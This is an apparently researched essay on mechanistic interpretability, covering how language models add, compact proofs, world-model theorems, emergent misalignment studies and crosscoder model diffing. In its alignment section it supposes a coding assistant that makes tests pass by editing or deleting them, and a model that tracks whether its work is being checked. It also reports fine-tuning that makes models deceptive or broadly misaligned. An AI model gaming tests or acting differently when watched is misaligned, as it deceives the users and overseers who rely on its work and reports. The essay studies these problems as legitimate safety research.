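If the two networks use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss. After 100 rounds, $s$ will be about 100 and the score about 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, $s$ is 200 and the score is 0.

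Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on their six hand-built solutions to the list-checking task. Pairs of networks that used the same solution got high scores. Pairs that used different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting solution with a counting one averaged 0.01. The test therefore seems to measure how similar two solutions are, as well as detect exact matches.

Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model and compared them on 200 sentences from the name task. The similarity scores were high within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and low between them, which agreed with the circuits that earlier researchers had found. But Pythia-160M was more similar than expected to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads may be the reason.

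The test requires knowing which parts are safe to change, but not a description of the algorithm. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took those parts from the published circuits, so an error in those circuits could affect the scores. The test also relies on models having similar representations, which can come from similar training text even if the models don't share a mechanism. The calibration used hand-built networks, so it doesn't show how well the test handles this problem. Clock and Pizza networks with the same frequencies would be a harder case because their number embeddings can match.

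## What is worth learning from a circuit that every solver would have?

Finding a circuit that every efficient solver has doesn't help us distinguish between those solvers, but it can help us learn whether a network is one of them. A good test score doesn't establish this, since some of the sorting transformers had perfect scores until the lists got longer. Suppose that 60% of the networks that pass some test use a method that works on all inputs, and 40% use a shortcut. Finding the general method in one of these networks then gives us $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or about 0.7, bits of information, and means that the network is likely to work on untested inputs.

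### How language models add small numbers

Ordinary addition is a good test case because language models learn it from general text and researchers disagree about how they do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represented numbers as a helix, which combines a line that tracks a number's size with circular Fourier features that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

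To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a fitted polynomial. They concluded that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

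Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama-3-8B is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it slightly raises the score of 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the behaviour, and 91% of these fitted a pattern of this kind. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%.

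The two accounts partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron responds to every result with remainder 4 modulo 5, its activity repeats every five numbers, so it can count as either a heuristic or part of a wave. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests, from a small sample of neurons in Llama-3-8B, that the heuristics may be parts of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that exact and heuristic methods can coexist in one model. The remaining disagreement is over whether the neurons together form a method that works for every pair of numbers or a set of rules that usually gives the right answer.

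For small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, the newest evidence favours a general method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle. For 18 + 4, the period-5 arrow points two fifths of the way round, because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. Neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but 180 degrees apart on the period-2 circle, so the short periods make them easier to tell apart. Removing the 28 neurons cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

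The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. It represents the months in a circle, as the statistics of text would produce, but it doesn't seem to add by moving around that circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. The 114 answers make sense because the features' six periods all divide 100, so the features are identical for 14 and 114.

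*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding a general addition circuit is a reason to trust the model on sums it hasn't seen, as long as the model keeps using the circuit. But a model can add correctly and still give the wrong answer. When Llama got the month wrong on problems like 20 months after October, the copied result was the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the error came when the model converted the sum to a month.

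In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code or word problems. When a model succeeded in one format but failed on the same numbers in another, they copied the neurons' activations from the first format into the second. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. But the copied activations already contained information about the right answer, so the experiment shows that later layers can use that information in any format. It doesn't show why the model failed to produce it.

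### Longer sums and the carry

A model that adds small numbers by a general method may still lack one for long numbers. Many models write an answer one digit at a time from the left, so they need the carry before they have computed the digits that produce it. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units digits produce a carry.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look only one digit ahead. In this example, the models would have to guess whether there is a carry. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' actual 95–98%. But they count all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common and comes from 10 of the 100 pairs. With random digits, the rule's accuracy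 is therefore

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

Gemma scored 97–98%, so it probably also gets some information from the units digits. The pattern of errors is better evidence for the rule. On purpose-built test sets, both models struggled when the tens digits added up to 9 and did well otherwise.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation that allows for partial information. They studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ places to the right of the current one, the carry is the whole part of

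$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

They propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some noise and then rounds down. For the first digit of 147 + 255, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, barely enough for a carry. For 147 + 293, it is 1.40. The errors clustered where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, and the best-fitting noise level was about 0.05. With that much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time and almost never miss the one in 147 + 293.

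Qwen3-4B got 86% of the digits right. The researchers tried to correct its output using column sums and carries read from its activations. Replacing these carries with the true ones raised accuracy from 87% to 96%, while replacing the column sums raised it only to 90.5%. The carry therefore seems to be the main weakness.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication learned to represent carries explicitly when the format put a space before each digit of the answer. The paper argues that the training data of large models never forced them to carry systematically. If so, finding a systematic carry in a language model would be informative, because many models can do well on typical sums without one.

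### From an explanation to a guarantee

Understanding a network's mechanism can also reduce the computation needed to prove that it works. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, but this quickly becomes impossible with longer lists or a wider range of numbers.

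They found that one network's head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention grows about 3.4 times with each step up in size, so a number ten below the maximum gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention as the maximum. A proof that uses this explanation can skip most of the inputs.

Attention takes a weighted average, so the effect of a mixed list lies between the effects of simpler ones. If the network is right about 50, 12, 12, 7 and about 50, 31, 31, 7, along with a few similar lists, it must also be right about 50, 12, 31, 7. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. An even shorter proof groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for the group. The proof must also assume that any part of the network the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible.

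| Proof | Computing operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, but treat related terms separately | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The difference between the last two rows comes from knowing how parts of the network relate. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. Their total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets $0 + (-10) = -10$. If we know that both depend on $y$, we can add them before taking the worst case and get 0.

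Small errors that the explanation doesn't cover are a larger obstacle. In practice they partly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination unless someone can explain why it won't occur. In some of the shorter proofs, allowing for the worst combination reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a problem in other networks too, and a language model has many more layers in which they can build up.

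*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further uses of the method and recommends it as a general test of mechanistic explanations. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

### Using a finding in other models

Gross and colleagues worked out their explanation on one network, but the same proof strategies worked on all 151 because the networks had learned the same method. Being able to reuse an explanation in this way is the main practical benefit of universality. Barez and colleagues trace the modern study of circuits to a research programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020. In that programme, universality determined what kind of research made sense. If the same features and circuits recur across networks, researchers can catalogue them once, as chemists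 catalogue the elements. If not, they have to concentrate on a few important models and start again when new ones replace them.

Whether a finding applies to other models depends on how one states it. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines that researchers find two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that track noun phrases. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this in a retrained copy. A claim about roughly which layer such heads appear in might hold more widely, because the layer is not arbitrary.

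Trott proposes comparing circuits by what they do, when they appear in training, which layers they occupy, how they connect to other parts of the model, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. What they do matters most, and researchers can test it by removing each circuit and comparing the effects. Induction circuits match across many models in most of these respects, so a finding about them in one model may well hold in others.

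Trott followed previous-token heads through the training of four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each. Models of the same size developed these heads at very similar times. The timing was also similar across sizes, though larger models developed the heads earlier and faster. The strongest heads in larger models also attended more consistently to the previous token. Trott measured only attention, so the study doesn't show that the heads have the same function in every model.

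Addition circuits will probably transfer less widely, because they depend on the tokeniser. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, so it must have some extra way to combine them.

### Equally competent models

A sceptic can accept these benefits but object that they concern only competence at the task. Ruling out a shortcut shows that a network will be right on more inputs, a proof establishes how often it is right, and a finding that transfers shows how other networks do the task. None of this distinguishes two models that add every pair of numbers correctly by the same method, even though they may differ in everything except addition.

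Models with the same score can fail on different inputs, and the mechanism can help predict which. For example, two models might both get 97% of first digits right even though only one has trouble with carries. Testing them on sums like 147 + 255 would reveal this difference in competence without looking inside either model, so the mechanism is useful here mainly for suggesting which sums to try. Baeumel and colleagues designed their test sets after probing their models to see which later digits the models represented while writing the first.

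Compact proofs come closer to answering the objection. The 151 networks had almost the same accuracy, but the guarantees from the shorter proofs varied around an average of 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. In some of these proofs, the guarantee tended to be higher when the network's attention followed the simple rule more closely. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ in how much we can prove about them, but the difference comes from how far each departs from the shared mechanism.

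Gross and colleagues note that the method can in principle apply to any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally, not only accuracy. A proof could therefore distinguish two models that add equally well but differ in some other way. But formally specifying that other behaviour is usually much harder than specifying the right answer to a sum.

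## Are the mechanisms that matter for alignment fixed by the training task?

Alignment researchers want to know what a model is trying to achieve and whether its developers intended that goal. A good training score is weak evidence, because a model can score well for the wrong reason. Suppose developers train a coding assistant by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Training could produce a model that aims to write working code, or one that aims to make the tests pass. If neither model could tamper with the tests during training, each could pass them only by writing working code, so both would earn the same score. They would behave differently only once they could edit the tests.

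A researcher who finds a task-forced circuit in one of these models still can't tell which model it is. The argument has four steps:

1. Both models perform the training task to the stated accuracy, so both are solvers.
2. Every efficient solver in the reference class has the task-forced circuits.
3. Both models are efficient.
4. Both models therefore have the task-forced circuits, and finding one doesn't show which model we have.

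### Checking the steps

The first step depends on how strict the stated accuracy is. If one model scores 99.1% and the other 99.0%, a threshold between the two scores excludes the second model, so the argument no longer applies to it. The second step is true by definition.

The third step is an assumption, and it can fail in either direction. A model that works out what its developers want, and does it only because that scores well, needs extra computation, so it might not count as efficient under a tight limit on size or computing steps. It could then lack a circuit that all the efficient solvers have, and finding that circuit would be evidence for the intended aim. But the intended solution can also be the less efficient one. Among the bracket transformers that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained, those with one layer never learned the nesting rule, only rules that needed less computation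 and worked equally well in training.

The fourth step doesn't need the assumption, which people often add, that training favours neither aim. If training produces the intended aim in 99 runs out of 100, the odds that a model has it are 99 to 1 both before and after we find a task-forced circuit. The assumption does affect how much is left to learn. Finding out which aim a model has gives us 1 bit of information if the two are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits on average if the odds are 99 to 1.

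There is still a difference to find inside the models, because two models of the same design that would act differently on some input must have different weights. That difference may be small. Both coding assistants could have the same circuit for planning a program and differ only in which quantity that circuit is used to increase.

### Agents that must model their world

The training task may force a model to develop some worrying traits. The ability to predict the consequences of its actions is a plausible example, since a model needs it to carry out any long plan, including a harmful one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently capable agents must have this ability.

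Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. For each action, there is a fixed probability $p$ that the agent will move from one given state to another. It receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals, and it achieves every such goal at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues show how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

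$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, if a door opens on 30% of pushes, the agent must push it 100 times and commit beforehand to either "at most $k$ openings" or "more than $k$". A competent agent will choose "more" when $k$ is 10 and "at most" when $k$ is 60. The value of $k$ at which it switches, near 30, reveals the probability.

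The agent doesn't have to be very good. With $p = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.092, even though the agent may succeed only half as often as it could. With $n = 10{,}001$, the bound falls to 0.0092. However, the theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for the next step needn't reveal anything about the probabilities.

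The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) drops both assumptions and requires good performance only on average. It measures performance by regret, the share of the best possible success rate that an agent fails to achieve.

When an agent can't see everything, it has to remember what it has seen. Suppose some event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent must bet on whether it will happen. An agent that can tell the histories apart wins 75% of its bets. An agent whose memory merges them wins half on average, however it bets, so its regret is $1 - 0.5/0.75$, or one third. In general,

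$$\text{regret} \ge q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how far the two chances lie on either side of one half (at least 0.25 here) and $q$ is how often the agent faces such a bet on histories it has merged. If its regret is only 1%, it can face such bets at most 3% of the time. This is the argument about counting to three again, with an allowance for error.

Nayebi also considers agents whose regret approaches zero and whose memories make no distinctions beyond those the bets require. Any two such agents must have the same memory states, though possibly under different names. Yamins and Nayebi point out that their own theorems give a stronger result for the networks they cover, because the translation between the two agents is then linear.

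Nayebi also shows that when the right answer to the same question changes with conditions, an agent with low regret must keep track of which condition it is in. This could apply to some of the traits that concern alignment researchers most. If a model's training score depends on whether someone is checking its work, every efficient solver has to keep track of whether someone is checking. Finding that the model does so would then be evidence about the training set-up, which the developers could change in response.

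### Why a world model doesn't reveal an aim

These theorems assume the agent is given its goal. Richens and colleagues describe three quantities: a goal, a world model and a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and the goals the agent was pursuing. Inferring the goal requires both the policy and the world model, and even those may not be enough. Richens and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that one can fully determine an agent's goal only by knowing how it would behave in several environments.

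A world model on its own is therefore compatible with any aim. Both coding assistants must be able to predict that a bug will make a test fail, and both may also be able to predict that deleting the test would hide the bug. One could use this knowledge to warn the user and the other to cheat. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states that its goals never test, and training never tested what these two models would do when they could edit a test.

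Finding a world model in a network is still evidence about what the network can do. Failing to find one could be more useful if it meant the network lacked one, because a network that can't predict how its developers would react to something can't reliably carry out a long plan that depends on their reaction. But a failed search for a separate world-model circuit wouldn't prove much, because the theorem by Richens and colleagues shows only that the policy contains the information. It doesn't show that the network has such a circuit or uses the information to plan.

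### Does narrow training force broad misalignment?

Emergent misalignment lets us study these questions in real language models. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The fine-tuning task was only to write insecure code, which a model could in principle learn to do without the broader misbehaviour.

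Many models can be fine-tuned on insecure code without becoming significantly more misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three more did so on one seed.

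They also saved copies of each model during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned all of it by step 8 of 40. The copies from steps 8 and 40 closely resemble the two models in the argument, since they were about equally good at writing insecure code but only the later one was broadly misaligned. Any mechanism required for writing insecure code must already have been present at step 8.

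There is also evidence that training favours the misaligned solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that was equally good at the narrow task but better aligned in general. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training loss. The two studies may be compatible, because the loss can keep falling after a model has learned to write insecure code reliably. If so, whether the task forces broad misalignment in a given model depends on how low the loss must be for the task to count as solved.

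The starting model makes a large difference too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a kind of misbehaviour had a rate of $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they scored the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

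so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They used only one seed per combination, and their fine-tuning method left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which might explain why it hardly responded. Even without it, the next lowest average was only 0.079.

Models that seem equally misaligned can also be misaligned in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask. In the typical pair, scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by 0.28, four times what measurement noise would produce.

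### A shared direction, and where it fails

When models do become misaligned, they may still do so by the same mechanism. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues claimed that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one direction in their activations. To find such a direction, researchers average a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned ones. Removing that direction from the activations should make the model behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions Soligo and colleagues found mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

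Li and colleagues noticed that several standard datasets have the same format. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips all pair a request for advice with an answer, while the insecure-code data consist of unfinished programs. They extracted directions from models trained on each format, and also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
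|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction could make a model more misaligned. The Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. This was a single test without a random direction for comparison, and removing one might also have raised the rate. The low similarities between directions are stronger evidence that emergent misalignment has no single direction, even among models that start from the same weights.

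Nadaf nevertheless found directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B that overlapped heavily across several domains, including code, before any harmful fine-tuning. To find them, Nadaf ran the model twice on the same text, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each domain. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing these directions from its activations throughout. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

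The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked the fine-tuning task itself. Li and colleagues doubt that the models simply adopt an evil persona. After harmful fine-tuning, their models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data, as measured in the base model's activations. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The two accounts are compatible, since fine-tuning could draw on an existing representation of reckless speakers mainly for questions that resemble the training data.

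### Three heads in common

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They made three misaligned models by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each one, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations in the misaligned direction. Out of 368 heads, the five with the largest effect for each model included the same three, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Two random sets of five would share 0.07 heads on average.

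They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

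The heads clearly matter for finance and sports. For medicine, their advantage over random heads is only about 11 percentage points, in a test of nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. On average, the transplanted outputs affected the receiving model's preference for misaligned answers 0.59 to 1.19 times as much as the receiving model's own outputs did, so the heads are partly interchangeable.

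The same three head numbers recur because all three models started from the same weights, in which those heads already had some function. The fine-tuning runs also used the same optimiser seed. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the task of giving bad advice could at most require some head with that function, rather than any particular one. Comparing three models with the same starting weights can't show whether the task requires even that.

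Nadaf's result has the same limitation. The activations of three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B had shifted in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes). But all three came from one model that already contained the relevant directions, so either this shared origin or a requirement of the task would explain the match.

Common ancestry also leaves open whether the original training task fixed the mechanism. Reckless and careful people write differently, so a good predictor of text has to track what kind of person is speaking. Pretraining may therefore force every language model to represent reckless speakers. In that case, finding the representation would show only that a model can predict what reckless people write.

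### Separating the task from common ancestry

To test which explanation is right, researchers need several base models with the same design and training data but different seeds. They would fine-tune each one on the same harmful datasets, using more than one fine-tuning seed, and compare the resulting mechanisms. If the mechanisms are as similar across base models as they are among fine-tuned versions of the same one, the tasks probably determine them, at least for that design and data. If they are much more similar among versions of the same base model, they probably come from that shared starting point. The comparison has to match attention heads by function rather than by index.

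*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) is the closest existing study, but it compares models that differ in much more than the seed. Syed gave small models from four families the same training on insecure code. Misalignment here meant only that code appeared in answers to questions that weren't about programming. Subtracting a model's own activation direction removed the code from 21 to 51 of 115 answers, and in three of the four families random directions did almost nothing. Syed also used a linear map to transfer directions between families. Six of the 12 transfers substantially reduced the unwanted code, but random directions did about as well. The study therefore gives no evidence of a shared mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the mechanisms differ either, because the linear map may have been too crude.

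Suitable base models already exist, though they are small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, making ten seeds per size. The largest size has 410 million weights, far fewer than the models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found emergent misalignment, so the effect may be too weak to study in the Pythia models. Larger models are expensive to pretrain, an obstacle that *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) avoids by using an artificial world instead of natural language. In that world, misalignment in a harder task seemed to spread to other areas only if the pretraining data had included the misaligned behaviour.

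*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used such a design on a related effect. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's preference, such as for a certain animal, by training on number sequences that the teacher wrote. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. The figures were 47% and 6 points when the two models shared initial weights but not data order, and 19% and 0.8 points when they shared neither. The effect didn't require common ancestry, but was much stronger with it. An experiment on emergent misalignment could likewise find that the mechanism depends partly on the training task and partly on the model's initial weights and data order.

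Evidence that all misaligned models share a mechanism would help researchers detect misalignment. A mechanism found in every misaligned model and no aligned model would distinguish the two groups perfectly. The argument about the two coding assistants doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to circuits that the training task forces on both. The presence of the three heads in Qwen isn't enough to identify a misaligned model, because the original, well-behaved model has them too. The misaligned versions differ from it in what those heads output, which researchers can see only by comparing the models.

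## How do researchers look for mechanisms that only one model has?

The most direct way to look for such mechanisms is to compare two models and set aside what they have in common. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that list the lines of a program that changed between versions. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was to review the safety of a new model by checking only how it differs from one already in use. Model diffing suits the problem of the two coding assistants because circuits that training forces on both should drop out of the comparison.

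We usually can't subtract one model's activations from the other's, because models of different designs may have activation vectors of different lengths, and separately trained models can represent the same information in different directions.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues get around this with a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and describes them with one dictionary of features. Feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ on text $x$, but a separate vector for each model:

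$$h^A(x) \approx b^A + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A, \qquad h^B(x) \approx b^B + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B,$$

where $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. Training reduces the errors in both approximations plus a penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\big),$$

which favours descriptions with few active features. If a feature helps to describe only model A, its vector for model B should shrink towards zero. The ratio

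$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^A\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

is therefore near 1 for features exclusive to A, near 0 for those exclusive to B, and near 0.5 for shared ones.

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with 1 million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, but most had no obvious meaning.

### Features that only look exclusive

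Some exclusive features are products of the penalty. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in a model's activations whenever it is present, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $y$. The cost is $(c-y)^2 + \lambda y$, which is lowest at

$$y = \max\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with strength 3 in a chat model and 0.4 in its base model gets reconstructed strengths of 2.5 and 0, so it wrongly looks exclusive to the chat model.

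The penalty also allows the crosscoder to represent a concept that both models have as two exclusive features, because a shared feature with a vector for each model receives the same penalty as two separate features with one vector each.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found both problems when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The crosscoder listed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version. The researchers scaled each feature's vector to best fit each model's activations, then compared the two scales. Most of the features were also present in the base model.

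They had much less trouble with a method called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise the length of the vectors. They then took the features that seemed most exclusive to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. The more exclusive half of these features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of an answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest.

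### Reserving space for differences

Crosscoders can also miss features that are exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain that a shared feature reduces the error for two models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, most of its entries therefore go to shared features. The exclusive features it does include are mainly ones that are active often, and these tend to mix several unrelated concepts.

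On artificial data, this effect appeared when researchers used a dictionary of 1,024 features to cover 700 true ones, but not when they used 4,096 to cover 450. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this as a case where an apparent difference between models comes partly from how researchers trained the dictionary.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) introduced the dedicated-feature crosscoder, which has one section for shared features, one for model A and one for model B. Features in A's section have a vector of exactly zero for B, so they can't become shared during training. On artificial data, this version found more of the truly exclusive features than a plain crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

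Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of models with different designs. They tested what a feature does by steering, which means adding its vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model generates text.

| Feature | Model (compared with) | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives | Qwen3-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | Writes pro-government propaganda | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do |
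| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B (Qwen3-8B) | Asserts American superiority | No clear change |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, but mostly makes them up |

For the two political features, Claude Opus 4.1 rated the steered answers to 30 prompts. Steering had a strong effect in the model with the feature and almost none in the other. As a further check, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder. They used the map to carry each feature into the other model, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All three features got the maximum score for exclusivity.

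That score means the linear map couldn't transfer the feature's effect. A map fitted to ordinary text might translate a rare feature badly even if the other model has an equivalent. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart of the Qwen feature, not that it lacks the concept.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because researchers had reason from earlier work to look for the political features. Most of the features in the exclusive sections didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method for screening and then following up with steering and other tests.

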